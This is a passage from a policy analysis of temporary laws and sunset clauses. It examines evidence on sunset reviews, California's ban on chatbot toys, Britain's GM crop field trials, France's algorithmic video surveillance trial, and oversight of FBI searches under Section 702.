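Researchers have also studied whether sunset laws make states richer or cheaper to run. Baugus and Bose cite a Nevada study's estimate that reviews saved Texas about $784 million over the 27 years to 2009, at a cost of about $29 million. They also cite a 2009 dissertation in which Jonathan Waller found that states with sunset laws spend slightly less per person than other states, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

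The most ambitious study is Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt's *An iridescent sunset*, published in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2025. They used state data from 1963 to 2022. Their first method compares income changes in states that adopted a sunset law with those in states that had not. Adoption was associated with an average rise in real GDP per person of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years, according to Quandt's summary in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*.

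An effect that large is hard to believe for laws that mostly reviewed boards and agencies. Much else changed in American states over those decades, and some of those changes may have coincided with sunset laws. Quandt says that the average effect shrinks meaningfully when the comparison leaves out poorly matched states, and that some groups of adopters show small or negative effects.

The second method compares a single state with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the policy change. By this measure, Tennessee gained about $3,000 per person after 1991, when it began making administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renewed them. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* also reports positive but statistically inconclusive results for New Hampshire and Utah, which put expiry dates on rules too.

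Jones and Quandt think the gains came from clearing out a backlog of low-value agencies and rules, which a state can do only once. That explanation could be true even if no legislature ever learned anything from a review. The study doesn't measure whether reviewers reached the right conclusions or whether legislators followed them, so we can't use it to estimate any of the rates that matter here.

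### What carries over to a technology ban

The table compares the counts. A dash means the study did not measure that rate or could not because of its design.

| Laws or evaluations counted | Done | On time | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 Israeli temporary laws | — (13% had an evaluation clause) | — | — |
| Major EU laws, 2000–2002 | 33% by the end of 2012 | — | — |
| Major EU laws, 2000–2004 | 42% | — | — |
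| 220 EU evaluations | — | — | 16%, by the European Parliament |
| 505 reviews in eleven US states | — | — | — (21% ended in elimination) |

The "on time" column is empty, although a legislature planning a temporary ban needs that rate most. The EU figures are a poor substitute. They cover all major laws, including those that never called for an evaluation, so laws that do order one should be evaluated more often than 33% or 42% of the time. But the Commission had at least ten years to evaluate the laws from 2000 to 2002. An evaluation that appears in year eight counts as done in that research but would come too late for a ban that expires in year three. The on-time rate for ordered evaluations could therefore be higher or lower than the EU figures, and the data don't show which.

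The finding that 52% of EU evaluations looked at effects applies better to AI rules. A legislature that asks only for "a report on the implementation of this Act" has a fair chance of getting one about procedures. The drafter can easily reduce that risk by writing the question about harm into the law.

Legislators would probably use evaluations of a temporary ban more often than the European Parliament's 16% rate suggests. Bans on new technologies tend to be controversial, and Parliament used evaluations of controversial laws more often. An approaching expiry date also gives legislators a reason to look at the subject, and members of the European Parliament usually had no such reason. But the book trade law shows that neither controversy nor a deadline guarantees that legislators will act on the findings, so it would be unwise to assume a rate near 100%.

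The American elimination rates should not be applied to product bans, because closing a dormant licensing board is a very different decision from lifting a ban on a product that companies want to sell. An industry gains when a ban lapses by default, but it often wants its licensing board to survive.

The Israeli figure of 44% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of an extension, since it comes from laws with real expiry dates. But it combines emergency powers, housing rules and experiments, and nobody has published a separate rate for bans. Anyone using it for a technology ban should treat it as a rough guess and plan for a possible extension.

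## Where data come from while a technology is banned

A ban makes a technology hard to study because it removes the use a study would observe. An auditor who wants to know how talking toys affect children has to find children who own them. If the ban works, there are very few, and if it doesn't, the remaining users are unusual. So a study is usually less likely to answer its question under a total ban than under any other kind of temporary law.

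### What researchers can still use

Researchers can still run laboratory tests under most bans, since they need only a few copies of the product. These tests can establish what the product does in a given situation, such as whether a toy will tell a child how to light a match. They provide much weaker evidence about how living with the product for months affects people.

Researchers can study long-term effects in a state or country without the ban, where far more people may be using the product and rare or slow harms are more likely to appear. But places differ in wealth, schooling and other laws, and a simple comparison picks up those differences too. A better method is to measure the same outcome in both places before and after the ban begins and compare the changes, which requires someone to collect the first measurements before the ban starts.

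Complaints, injury reports and company logs from before the ban can show which problems came up early. But these records cover early buyers and old versions of the product, and companies have little reason to keep their logs once they can no longer sell it.

An exempted trial lets a limited number of people use the technology legally while researchers study the effects. Researchers can assign the product at random, which is the best way to separate its effects from existing differences between people who would choose it and people who wouldn't. But such a trial is slow and expensive, and it exposes participants to the harm that prompted the ban.

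### California's ban on chatbot toys

California's governor signed Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026. The bill bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot, holding them with intent to sell, or offering them to a retailer. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. A toy is a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The ban ends on 1 January 2031. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), does not order a study or exempt research.

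The closest thing to a research exemption is in the definition of a companion chatbot, which excludes bots used only for "internal research". A company could probably rely on this exclusion to test a prototype on its own staff, but it would be hard to argue that it covers a bot that children use at home.

The ban also doesn't cover owning or using a toy, so families can keep the ones they have. A university could perhaps buy toys in another state and lend them to Californian families, because the text doesn't mention lending. But the text forbids anyone to "exchange" these toys and doesn't define the word, so lending might count as an exchange. Under the enforcement rules that apply to the ban, an injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so many universities would want clearer permission before lending toys.

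An earlier law will still produce some related data. From July 2027, it requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must publish data from the reports. The data will mostly concern chatbots on phones and computers. They may help answer questions about chatbots in general, but not whether a three-year-old reacts differently when the chatbot is inside a teddy bear.

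### The objection that the ban prevents research

Two weeks before the governor signed the bill, Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, argued that it would leave California knowing no more about AI toys in 2031 than it does now (*Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, 2026). He accepts that researchers know very little about these toys, but objects that a sales ban removes the conditions under which they could learn more.

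His example of careful research without a ban is a University of Cambridge study in which researchers observed 14 young children playing with a leading AI toy. When one three-year-old told the toy "I'm sad", it misheard, cheerfully called itself a "happy little bot" and invited the child to pick another topic. The observations were part of a year-long project on children up to age five. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, the researchers also ran an online survey and held focus groups with early years educators. The researchers did not call for a ban. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* lists their recommendations as tighter regulation and safety marks on the packaging.

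Observing 14 children can reveal that a toy misses a child's distress, but it can't establish how often serious harm occurs. If researchers see no case of some harm among *n* children, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 14 children, the exact figure is 19%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 children with no cases, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. Hinduja also points out that an afternoon in a laboratory can't show what a year of ordinary use does to a developing child, and he thinks researchers need to study this while the toys are in people's homes.

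He is right about the year of ordinary use, but he overstates what the ban prevents. The ban was the first of its kind in the United States, so the toys remain on sale in other states and researchers can study families there. The ban also creates a large group of children with less access to the toys. Comparing them with children in other states would be useful, but the law doesn't assign anyone to measure both groups.

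Hinduja's other main example also partly undermines his argument. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested AI toys in 2025 and found that a teddy bear called Kumma told its testers where to find knives, explained how to light a match and drifted into sexually explicit conversation. Its safeguards worked at first but failed as the conversations got longer. The company withdrew the bear and ran a safety audit, and the returned bear no longer gave instructions for starting a fire or took part in sexual conversations. Hinduja takes this as proof that public testing works better than a ban. But adult researchers did the testing with a handful of toys, and they could do the same under SB 867 with toys from another state. The ban does remove the company's reason to fix the bear for California, because a safe version is also illegal there.

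That loss of incentive could also reduce the evidence. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, predicts in its testimony *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that the ban would limit what lawmakers could learn from manufacturers, and that lawmakers would be no closer to a regulatory framework when it expired.

### The case for a pause to write rules

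The bill's supporters mostly asked for time to write safety standards and didn't promise new evidence. When Senator Steve Padilla first announced the bill, he wanted a pause in which to write safety guidelines, and objected to children being "lab rats" for technology companies, according to his office's press release *Author of Nation's First Chatbot Protections*. In a letter of support quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), the bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Children Now, complained that research and safeguards had both fallen behind the toys, and asked for time for policymakers and experts to develop standards.

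This is a reasonable answer to Hinduja if laboratory tests can supply the facts the standards depend on. A rule against explaining how to light a match doesn't require a year of data from home use, and repeated long conversations in a laboratory would show whether a toy's safeguards weaken. A limit on daily use, or a minimum age for a toy that remembers what a child has told it, is harder to set because it depends on how attachment develops over months. Children Now's own letter lists unhealthy attachment among its concerns.

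The bigger weakness is that SB 867 doesn't require any agency to propose a standard by 2030, or the legislature to consider one. Political support may partly make up for this. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, so many legislators care about the subject. But if they are busy with something else in 2030, the toys will become legal again without a new standard or a mandated study.

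### Britain's trials of genetically modified crops

The British government faced a similar choice in the late 1990s over genetically modified (GM) beet, maize and oilseed rape. *An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* explains that several of these crops had already cleared most regulatory hurdles for commercial growing. Farmers could spray powerful weedkillers over the growing crops without killing them, and critics worried that this would remove the wild plants that farmland birds and other species depend on. In 1999 the industry agreed to hold back commercial planting while the government paid for large field trials, the Farm Scale Evaluations.

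The trials tested a narrow hypothesis, that managing GM crops has the same effect as managing comparable conventional crops on the number and diversity of wild plants and invertebrates. According to the Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Farm scale evaluations of herbicide tolerant genetically modified crops*, a consortium of three research institutes counted the seeds in the soil, the plants in the crop and at the field edge, and the invertebrates.

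The researchers in the trial split each field in half and assigned the GM crop to one half at random, with the conventional crop in the other. *Design of the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* lists the reasons for using half-fields, including the supply of suitable fields, the focus on vegetation and the need to reduce variability. Two halves of a field share soil, weather, farmer and history, so comparing them cancels out most of what makes one farm weedier than another.

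A little arithmetic shows how much this helps. If counts vary between fields with variance σ², and the two halves of a field have correlation ρ, the average difference across *n* split fields has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*.

With *n* whole fields of GM crop and *n* of conventional crop on unrelated farms, the variance of the estimated difference between them would be 2σ²/*n*. If the correlation ρ between the two halves of a split field were 0.75, 60 split fields would be as precise as 240 whole GM fields and 240 whole conventional ones. The study used close to 60 split fields for each crop species. Its field-margin component used 59 sites for maize, 66 for beet and 67 for spring oilseed rape.

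The design suited plants better than animals that move around. Birds can feed in both halves of a field, so the trials could measure changes in their food supply but not directly in their numbers.

The results came out in October 2003 and differed by crop. Walgate's *Mixed results in GM crop trial* reported that GM beet and spring oilseed rape reduced biodiversity in and around the fields, while GM maize increased it. The trials had tested the weedkillers and their timing more than the genetic modification itself. The Scottish Crop Research Institute, one of the three institutes, concluded that using the beet and oilseed rape as the companies recommended would speed up the decline in farmland biodiversity.

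The conventional maize was easy for the GM maize to outperform because most farmers had treated it with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw. The comparison was fair in 2000 but was already going out of date by 2003. A trial that compared AI toys with today's tablets and apps could easily go out of date in the same way.

In March 2004 the government announced that it would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and spring oilseed rape as managed in the trials. It accepted the maize in principle, on conditions that included further study of what would happen without atrazine. Within weeks Bayer, the company behind the maize, gave up its plans to sell it in Britain and blamed the conditions. The researchers had also studied winter oilseed rape, but NERC's *Farm scale evaluations of herbicide tolerant genetically modified crops* dates the main paper on it to March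 2005, a year after the decision.

*The field-scale evaluation of herbicide-tolerant genetically modified crops conducted in the UK*, a later review, describes the trials as one of the largest experiments ever on the environmental effects of particular farming practices. It calls the results robust but raises cost as a concern about repeating the trials. The trials didn't settle the wider British argument about GM food, which was also about safety, corporate power and whether people wanted it at all. But the results differed by crop, which ministers could not have learned under a total ban. The companies had a good reason to cooperate because they had agreed to wait for the results, whereas toy companies in California get their market back in 2031 whether or not anyone studies their products.

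### France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance

France instead permitted the technology temporarily. Article 10 of its law of 19 May 2023 on the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games let police and transport operators run software on live camera footage until 31 March 2025. They could use it only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events that were especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence. The permission covered the venues and their surroundings, along with public transport and the roads leading to them. The software could alert staff to predetermined events but could not use facial recognition.

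The law required the government to send Parliament an evaluation three months before the trial ended. A decree assigned the evaluation to a committee with an independent chair, thirteen independent members and ten representatives of the services using or overseeing the technology. The independent members included two deputies, two senators, and specialists in data protection, digital technology and civil liberties.

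The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) describes how little time the committee had. It started work in February 2024, but the government didn't appoint all its members until June. The committee settled its evaluation plan on 25 July, the day before the Olympic opening ceremony. It had about nine months in all, and for most of that time operators were still learning to adjust the software. Nearly all of the testing involved software from one company, Wintics. Only the city of Cannes tried the rival system from Videtics.

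The table gives the committee's judgement for each type of detection. The figures from RATP, which runs the Paris metro, are for the Olympics, and those from the Paris police are for the Paralympics.

| Type of detection | Committee's judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden area | Broadly satisfactory | RATP: 1,222 correct alerts, 324 false |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Broadly satisfactory | Paris police: 21 alerts, none false |
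| Crowd density | Broadly satisfactory | RATP: 305 correct alerts, 41 false |
| Sudden crowd movement | Uncertain | Paris police: 2 alerts, neither false |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | RATP: 42 correct alerts, 151 false |
| Firearms | Uneven | Cannes only: many false alerts, with some improvement later |
| Fires | Very poor | Paris police: 7 alerts, 3 false |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very poor | Paris police dropped it after early tests |

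The software made some fairly basic errors, such as mistaking car headlights and illuminated signs for fires. In Cannes, it once took the pavement for a fallen person, and people scratching their noses during the film festival set off the firearm detector. At railway stations, it reported benches, puddles and seated homeless people as abandoned objects. Results in stations and streets also differed from those in the pre-contract laboratory tests, partly because of weather, lighting and camera height.

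Even correct alerts were rarely useful. RATP counted 1,569 of them during the Olympics and passed 14 to its control centre for possible action. SNCF, the national railway, counted 102 correct alerts for abandoned objects over the same period, but 81 of these were for cleaning equipment. In Cannes, the festival produced 37,194 alarms, none of which required sending anyone to the scene. Officers in Cannes went to check only one alert, which was for a blunt sword that someone had won at a fairground stall.

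### What the French trial failed to measure

The committee could calculate how many alerts were correct but usually not how many events the software missed. Let *TP* be the number of correct alerts, *FP* the number of false ones and *FN* the number of missed events. Precision and recall are then

precision = *TP*/(*TP* + *FP*) and recall = *TP*/(*TP* + *FN*).

RATP's figures give the software a precision of 79% for detecting entry into forbidden areas, but its recall is almost entirely unknown. The software might have caught 1,222 of 1,300 intrusions, or 1,222 of 5,000.

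Someone has to watch a sample of the same footage without the software to find the events it missed. The committee asked for this several times, but only some operators did it, and only occasionally. The committee also wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag on a platform, to test whether the system detected them. The Paris police did no systematic check for missed events, citing a lack of time and resources. At one Paralympic site, the software detected two police patrols in a restricted area. The police checked whether there had been any other patrols only after the committee asked, and found none.

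The Olympics were also a poor test. There were so many police, soldiers and volunteers around the venues that the software added little, and at one stadium the police pointed a camera at a side entrance that officers were already guarding. The permission covered only particular events, so operators couldn't adjust the system properly beforehand. Cannes got better results at its Christmas market, which lasted longer than most of the other events.

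A temporary permission lets researchers observe real use, but doesn't guarantee anyone will learn much from it. The committee found that the technology had a limited but real operational benefit, and left politicians to choose between ending the trial, extending it and making it permanent.

### Extensions to 2027 and 2030

Supporters of the trial tried to extend it almost immediately. Pauget's *Amendement n° 211 (Rect)* proposed using a bill on transport security to move the trial's expiry date from 31 March 2025 to 31 December 2027. Parliament accepted the amendment, but on 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council ruled that the extension had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill. The original permission had already run out, so the trial had no legal basis. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology, later cited the ruling in a submission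 to the Council.

The Sénat concluded in 2025 that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and favoured an extension. The Assemblée nationale also said in a report that it was too early to judge. This was a fair reading of the data, but it means that poor measurement helped the people who wanted to keep the system, because every gap in the evidence was a reason to continue the trial.

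The government's bill for the 2030 Winter Games revived the trial until 31 December 2027, with the next evaluation due three months before that. In the Assemblée nationale's committee debate, a supporter argued that the first trial had been too short and that this one should continue, though not forever. *Amendement n° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) would have ended the trial a year earlier, on 31 December 2026, but the committee rejected it, and the extension to 2027 became law.

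In July 2026, before the second evaluation, Parliament passed a broad law on public order known as RIPOST, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, as RTL reported in *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The bill had at one point lost its article on the surveillance trial. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed restoring the article with an end date of 31 December 2030 and moving the evaluation deadline from 2027 to 2030.

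Article 50 of the final law extends the trial to 2030 and widens it beyond temporary events to the surroundings of buildings and other public places that face particular risks, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). Each authorisation can last up to three months, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat continues. The group says it is unclear whether the evaluation committee will return.

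Wider use could fix one flaw in the first trial by giving operators more time to adjust the software to each site. But unless someone also measures missed events, the next report will lack that data too.

Two attempts to legalise similar software in shops have so far failed. The Assemblée nationale adopted a proposal that would let shops at particular risk of theft or assault use it until 31 December 2027, but only to prevent theft. The proposal then stalled. La Quadrature du Net reports that the deputy Paul Midy tried to add the proposal's content to RIPOST and that a joint committee of the two chambers removed it. According to the group, many shops already use such software illegally.

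### What a research exemption needs

A research exemption should first make the whole trial lawful. For a toy, that means making or importing it, giving it to families, repairing it and updating its software. Participants also need time to set the product up before measurement begins. The French law made this difficult because it was limited to particular events. The exemption should protect researchers and suppliers from penalties for breaking the ban, but not from claims for injuries they cause through carelessness.

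The law also needs to name the harm the trial should measure and the comparison it should make. For example, it could ask whether children who use an AI toy for a year spend less time playing with other children than similar children without it, since "the effect of AI toys on children" is too vague to answer. Families who volunteer could enter a lottery in which half receive the toy now and half receive it at the end of the trial if the results are reassuring. The lottery serves the same purpose as splitting a field, and because all the families wanted the toy, it avoids comparing enthusiastic families with reluctant ones.

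The size of the trial should depend on the question it is meant to answer. Suppose 10% of children would show some problem without the toy, and the legislature wants to know whether the toy raises that to 15%. The trial then needs about 680 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes only about 200 in each group. Either trial would be far smaller than the pilot in the earlier example, which covered a tenth of the market. Trials of this size could not reliably measure a very rare harm, such as a toy encouraging self-harm, so researchers would have to look for it in laboratory tests and in reports from places where the toys are on sale.

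Researchers need to find what the product's own safeguards miss. With parents' permission, they could read a random sample of complete conversations, including those the company's filters passed as safe. They could also stage difficult conversations at regular intervals, as the French committee wanted operators to stage abandoned bags. If a company supplies only the conversations its filters flagged, researchers can see correct and false alerts but not the cases the filters missed, which was the problem in Paris.

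Trials are harder with AI toys than with crops because a toy may get a new language model halfway through. Freezing the software for a year would make the results easier to interpret, but it could leave children using toys with known safety flaws. It seems better to allow updates, record which version each child used, and put old and new versions through the same laboratory tests. If the versions behave similarly, the trial's results probably still apply; if not, the legislature will at least know that the results describe an older product.

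The trial has to start early in the ban. In the British crop trials, publication came thirteen months after the last field measurements for the spring-sown crops. A toy trial with a year of home use and a similar delay would take more than two years, even if recruitment were instant. The legislature also has to decide who will pay and whether companies must take part. Companies have little reason to volunteer, so the law could require any company that wants to sell the toys after the ban to supply them for testing first.

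An exemption can also turn into a market. A cap on the number of users, a ban on advertising and a fixed end date would limit this. Any increase in the cap should require a new research question. Otherwise the trial can grow as the French one has, with each expansion justified by the need for more experience.

Even a well-designed trial may not satisfy legislators who share Padilla's objection to using children as test subjects. As in medical trials, parents can consent, children can refuse, and an independent board can stop the trial if serious problems appear, but some legislators may still think no child should take part. They would then have to rely on data from states where the toys are legal, which would require surveying children in California and elsewhere before the ban begins. SB 867 leaves very little time for that, since new California statutes normally take effect on 1 January.

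## Who carries out the study and what they are allowed to see

Even when good records of a technology exist, they usually belong to the agency or company whose conduct is in question, so few study bodies are independent and also have full access. Study bodies also differ in expertise and funding.

Auditors and inspectors general have permanent staff and legal powers to obtain documents, but they may need the agency's specialists to interpret them. A board can combine several kinds of expertise, but it depends on whoever appoints its members. Contractors and universities can supply rare skills quickly, but they see only what others give them, and a contractor hoping for more work has a reason not to upset the client. Companies can report on themselves at little public cost, but they control what gets measured.

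Section 702, a US surveillance power, is a good example of these differences because an inspector general, an oversight board, a court and several outside groups have examined the same searches.

### What Section 702 permits

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad, and requires American communications companies to help. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the agencies don't need a court order for each target. They submit their procedures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which can approve collection for up to a year. The court's orders are classified when it issues them. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA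 Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The agencies may not target Americans, but they collect and keep Americans' conversations with foreign targets. FBI staff can search the collected data for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. They must be looking for foreign intelligence, reasonably tailor each search to that purpose, and have specific facts suggesting that the search will succeed.

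Congress created Section 702 in 2008 as a temporary permission and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, each time with a new expiry date. By about 2016, Justice Department lawyers were finding many more improper FBI searches. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as staff applied them, violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by a group that wants a warrant requirement, lists improper searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

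The 2024 renewal, which became law on 20 April, lasted two years. It required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American, and required the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days. It also prohibited most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. But it expanded the permission to cover more kinds of companies and intelligence on drug trafficking, and left out the warrant requirement that privacy groups wanted.

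Congress also ordered new studies. The Justice Department's inspector general had 545 days to report on the FBI's searches, and the Director of National Intelligence had to study whether technology could monitor those searches in near real time. The technology study concluded that the FBI lacked the resources to install such a system within a year.

### The inspector general's review

The inspector general's office (DOJ OIG) published its report on 2 October 2025, two weeks early and more than six months before the permission was due to expire. The office's mandated audits of an earlier phone-records power, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, were late.

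The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) obtained FBI and court documents, interviewed 26 people and watched demonstrations of the search systems for *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). It found that the FBI had adopted all the search reforms in the 2024 law and that known improper searches had fallen substantially. Most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors.

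However, the inspector general did not check individual searches, and relied instead on the legal judgements of the Justice Department's National Security Division, which audits the searches and reports violations to the court. This gave the inspector general access to specialists, but the review left out any search the division had missed.

The deadline also limited the evidence to one year of searches under the new law, and the office declined to conclude that the improvement would last. A two-year permission leaves little time for a longer study, because one that covered most of the second year would have arrived too late for Congress to use.

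The inspector general also had some trouble with access. Dan Bongino, who became the FBI's deputy director near the end of the period under review, declined a voluntary interview. The office decided not to try to compel his testimony because he had held the job for so little of that period. It did interview his predecessor.

Money was a problem throughout. The FBI's internal audit office consistently had more than a dozen vacant posts and was due to lose half its small workforce when a contract ended in 2026. DOJ OIG had to send its report to media contacts as a PDF because its website was offline after the organisation that hosted it ran out of funding (DOJ OIG 2025). The FBI disagreed with one of the report's four recommendations, according to the same announcement.

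### The searches nobody counted

The best-known evidence that the reforms worked is the fall in FBI searches for Americans. Each year's figure covers the twelve months to the end of November.

| Year | Counted searches |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The count fell by 87% between 2023 and 2025, but the largest drop came earlier. The 2021 figure was unusually high because of one investigation into foreign hackers. That year, the FBI changed its systems to leave Section 702 data out of a search unless the user chose to include them, and began requiring approval for large batches of searches. Both changes came before the 2024 law. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that the FBI did not explain the 2025 increase in its letter to Congress.

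Nobody had properly studied why staff were searching less. Some FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they worried that staff might miss threats. They mentioned paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment, which some employees called "FISA jail". None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves. The drop in searches could therefore reflect fewer unjustified searches, fewer justified ones, or both.

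The count also omits searches that staff ran with a filtering tool. After searching the data, an FBI employee could open a list of people who had communicated with a foreign target, pick one, and read that person's messages. The FBI had used the tool since 2014 and didn't treat choosing a name from the list as a new search. If the name belonged to an American, the system did not require a reason or approval, and it kept no record of the choice.

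Justice Department lawyers learned of the tool in August 2024. They had no access to the system but sometimes watched FBI staff use it during visits to field offices. In February 2025 they concluded that each use of the filter was a separate search, and the FBI switched it off. The FBI later brought it back with the normal prompts and records, but nobody can reconstruct how often staff had used it.

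The Justice Department thought most filtered searches would have had a proper purpose if the original search did, because the filter only narrowed the results. That is a reasonable argument about how much extra information the FBI saw, but it doesn't show that the FBI had a good reason to single out a particular American. An employee could legitimately search for a foreign suspect's messages and then use the filter to read those of an American journalist who had contacted the suspect. The law requires a separate justification for singling out the journalist.

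Uncounted searches also weaken the FBI's compliance rate. The Justice Department judged that 98.5% of counted searches for Americans between April and November 2024 followed the procedures. Let *C* be the number of counted searches and *U* the number of filtered searches for Americans. The inspector general thought that such filtered searches probably broke the rules on approval and record-keeping, even when their purpose was proper. If all of them did, the true compliance rate was

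0.985 × *C*/(*C* + *U*).

The rate would fall to about 90% if there were one uncounted search for every ten counted ones, and to 49% if there were as many uncounted searches as counted ones. About fifteen uncounted searches a day across the whole FBI would have doubled the 2024 total.

Some of the fall may have come from employees switching to the filter, since they had more reason to use it once ordinary searches required more paperwork. But the filter doesn't prove that the fall was an illusion, because the FBI wasn't counting filtered searches in 2023 either.

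In January testimony, Goitein (2026) warned that the actual number might be much higher because the FBI had not tracked all its searches. The problem may also have continued after the FBI fixed the first filter. The Brennan Center's briefing cites press reports that a classified court opinion from March 2026 describes a similar tool at the FBI and others at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). If those reports are right, the 2025 figures are also incomplete.

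### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is supposed to be a more independent check. It normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business. In January 2025 President Trump asked the three Democratic members to resign and fired them when they did not. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican who had worked in the Justice Department during his first term.

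The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board approved a new study of Section 702 in December 2024, while it still had a quorum. Its staff published the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) on 2 April, eighteen days before Section 702 was due to expire. They used a rule that allowed publication without a quorum, so the board never voted on the findings.

Lack of access does not seem to have been the main difficulty. The staff received classified material and briefings from the FBI, the NSA, the CIA and other agencies, and gave Congress a more detailed, classified version of their report. They concluded that Section 702 remained highly valuable and that the reforms had helped, though they thought it was too early to evaluate them fully. They acknowledged that nobody could count past uses of the filter, but judged the privacy risk minimal because the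 filter's results would nearly always have been among those of the original search.

The report's main evidence of the programme's value is that 63% of articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained Section 702 information reported by the NSA. This is good evidence that officials use the programme heavily, but much weaker evidence about whether the FBI needs to search the collected data for Americans without a warrant. That is a separate question from whether the NSA should collect foreigners' messages.

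Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) says the report's concern about the FBI searching too little is notable because the watchdog has historically focused on misuse. The American Civil Liberties Union said the report came from one member who was hostile to civil liberties concerns. A spokesperson for the board replied that in October 2024 the full board had adopted the rule on publishing without a quorum.

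The reply addresses the complaint about procedure, but the board was still missing members. In 2023 its Democratic majority recommended court approval for searches for Americans, and Williams dissented. Readers of that report could compare two interpretations of the same secret evidence, but in 2026 they got only one.

The board's staff also used the inspector general's report and Justice Department figures to support their view of FBI compliance. The inspector general had relied on the Justice Department's audits, and those audits depended on FBI records. The two reviews therefore provide less independent confirmation of each other than they seem to.

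### The lapse of June 2026

Congress postponed the expiry date from 20 April to 12 June 2026 and then let Section 702 lapse, for reasons that had little to do with either review. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had opposed an extension since Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and Trump loyalist, to oversee the intelligence agencies. In a story on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick and Cushing blamed Trump's attempt to tie renewal to a voting bill he could not pass. Both disputes made it harder to assemble a majority from members already divided over warrants.

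Collection continued because the 2008 law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the court gave its latest one-year approval in March 2026. Companies therefore still have to hand over data and are still legally protected when they do. The Brennan Center calculates that this approval runs until 17 March 2027. After that, without a new law, the government will generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

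This arrangement avoids an abrupt loss of intelligence, but it makes the sunset clause much weaker. An agency that gets a new approval just before the deadline can keep collecting for most of another year without a vote. Anyone drafting a temporary permission should decide whether existing approvals may outlast it, and for how long.

The public still can't read the March 2026 opinion that keeps the programme running. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish it within fifteen days, in a letter that another senator read into the record on 30 April. In September, the government missed a legal deadline to declassify it (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the opinion on 24 November. Cato Institute (2026) had requested FBI records of violations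 and complained that the first 128 pages were not due until 15 August, two months after the lapse.

Renewal remains unsettled. In November the heads of the Justice Department, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked Congress to restore the law. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the top Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees also want renewal before the new Congress takes over. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the programme, opposes renewal before then without major reforms, and has said he has never felt so close to real reform.

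The likely route is the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects that the new Democratic majority would reform the programme if the decision were delayed until that majority took office. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), Demand Progress announced a letter in which it and 26 other groups opposed using the defence bill. As of 18 November, lawmakers had not decided whether to use it.

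### Europe's permission to scan private messages

The European Union also temporarily permitted surveillance, but depended on companies to supply the evidence. Regulation 2021/1232 allowed but did not require webmail and messaging companies to scan private communications for child sexual abuse material and for adults trying to groom children. Companies needed this exemption to keep scanning because EU confidentiality rules had covered their services since December 2020.

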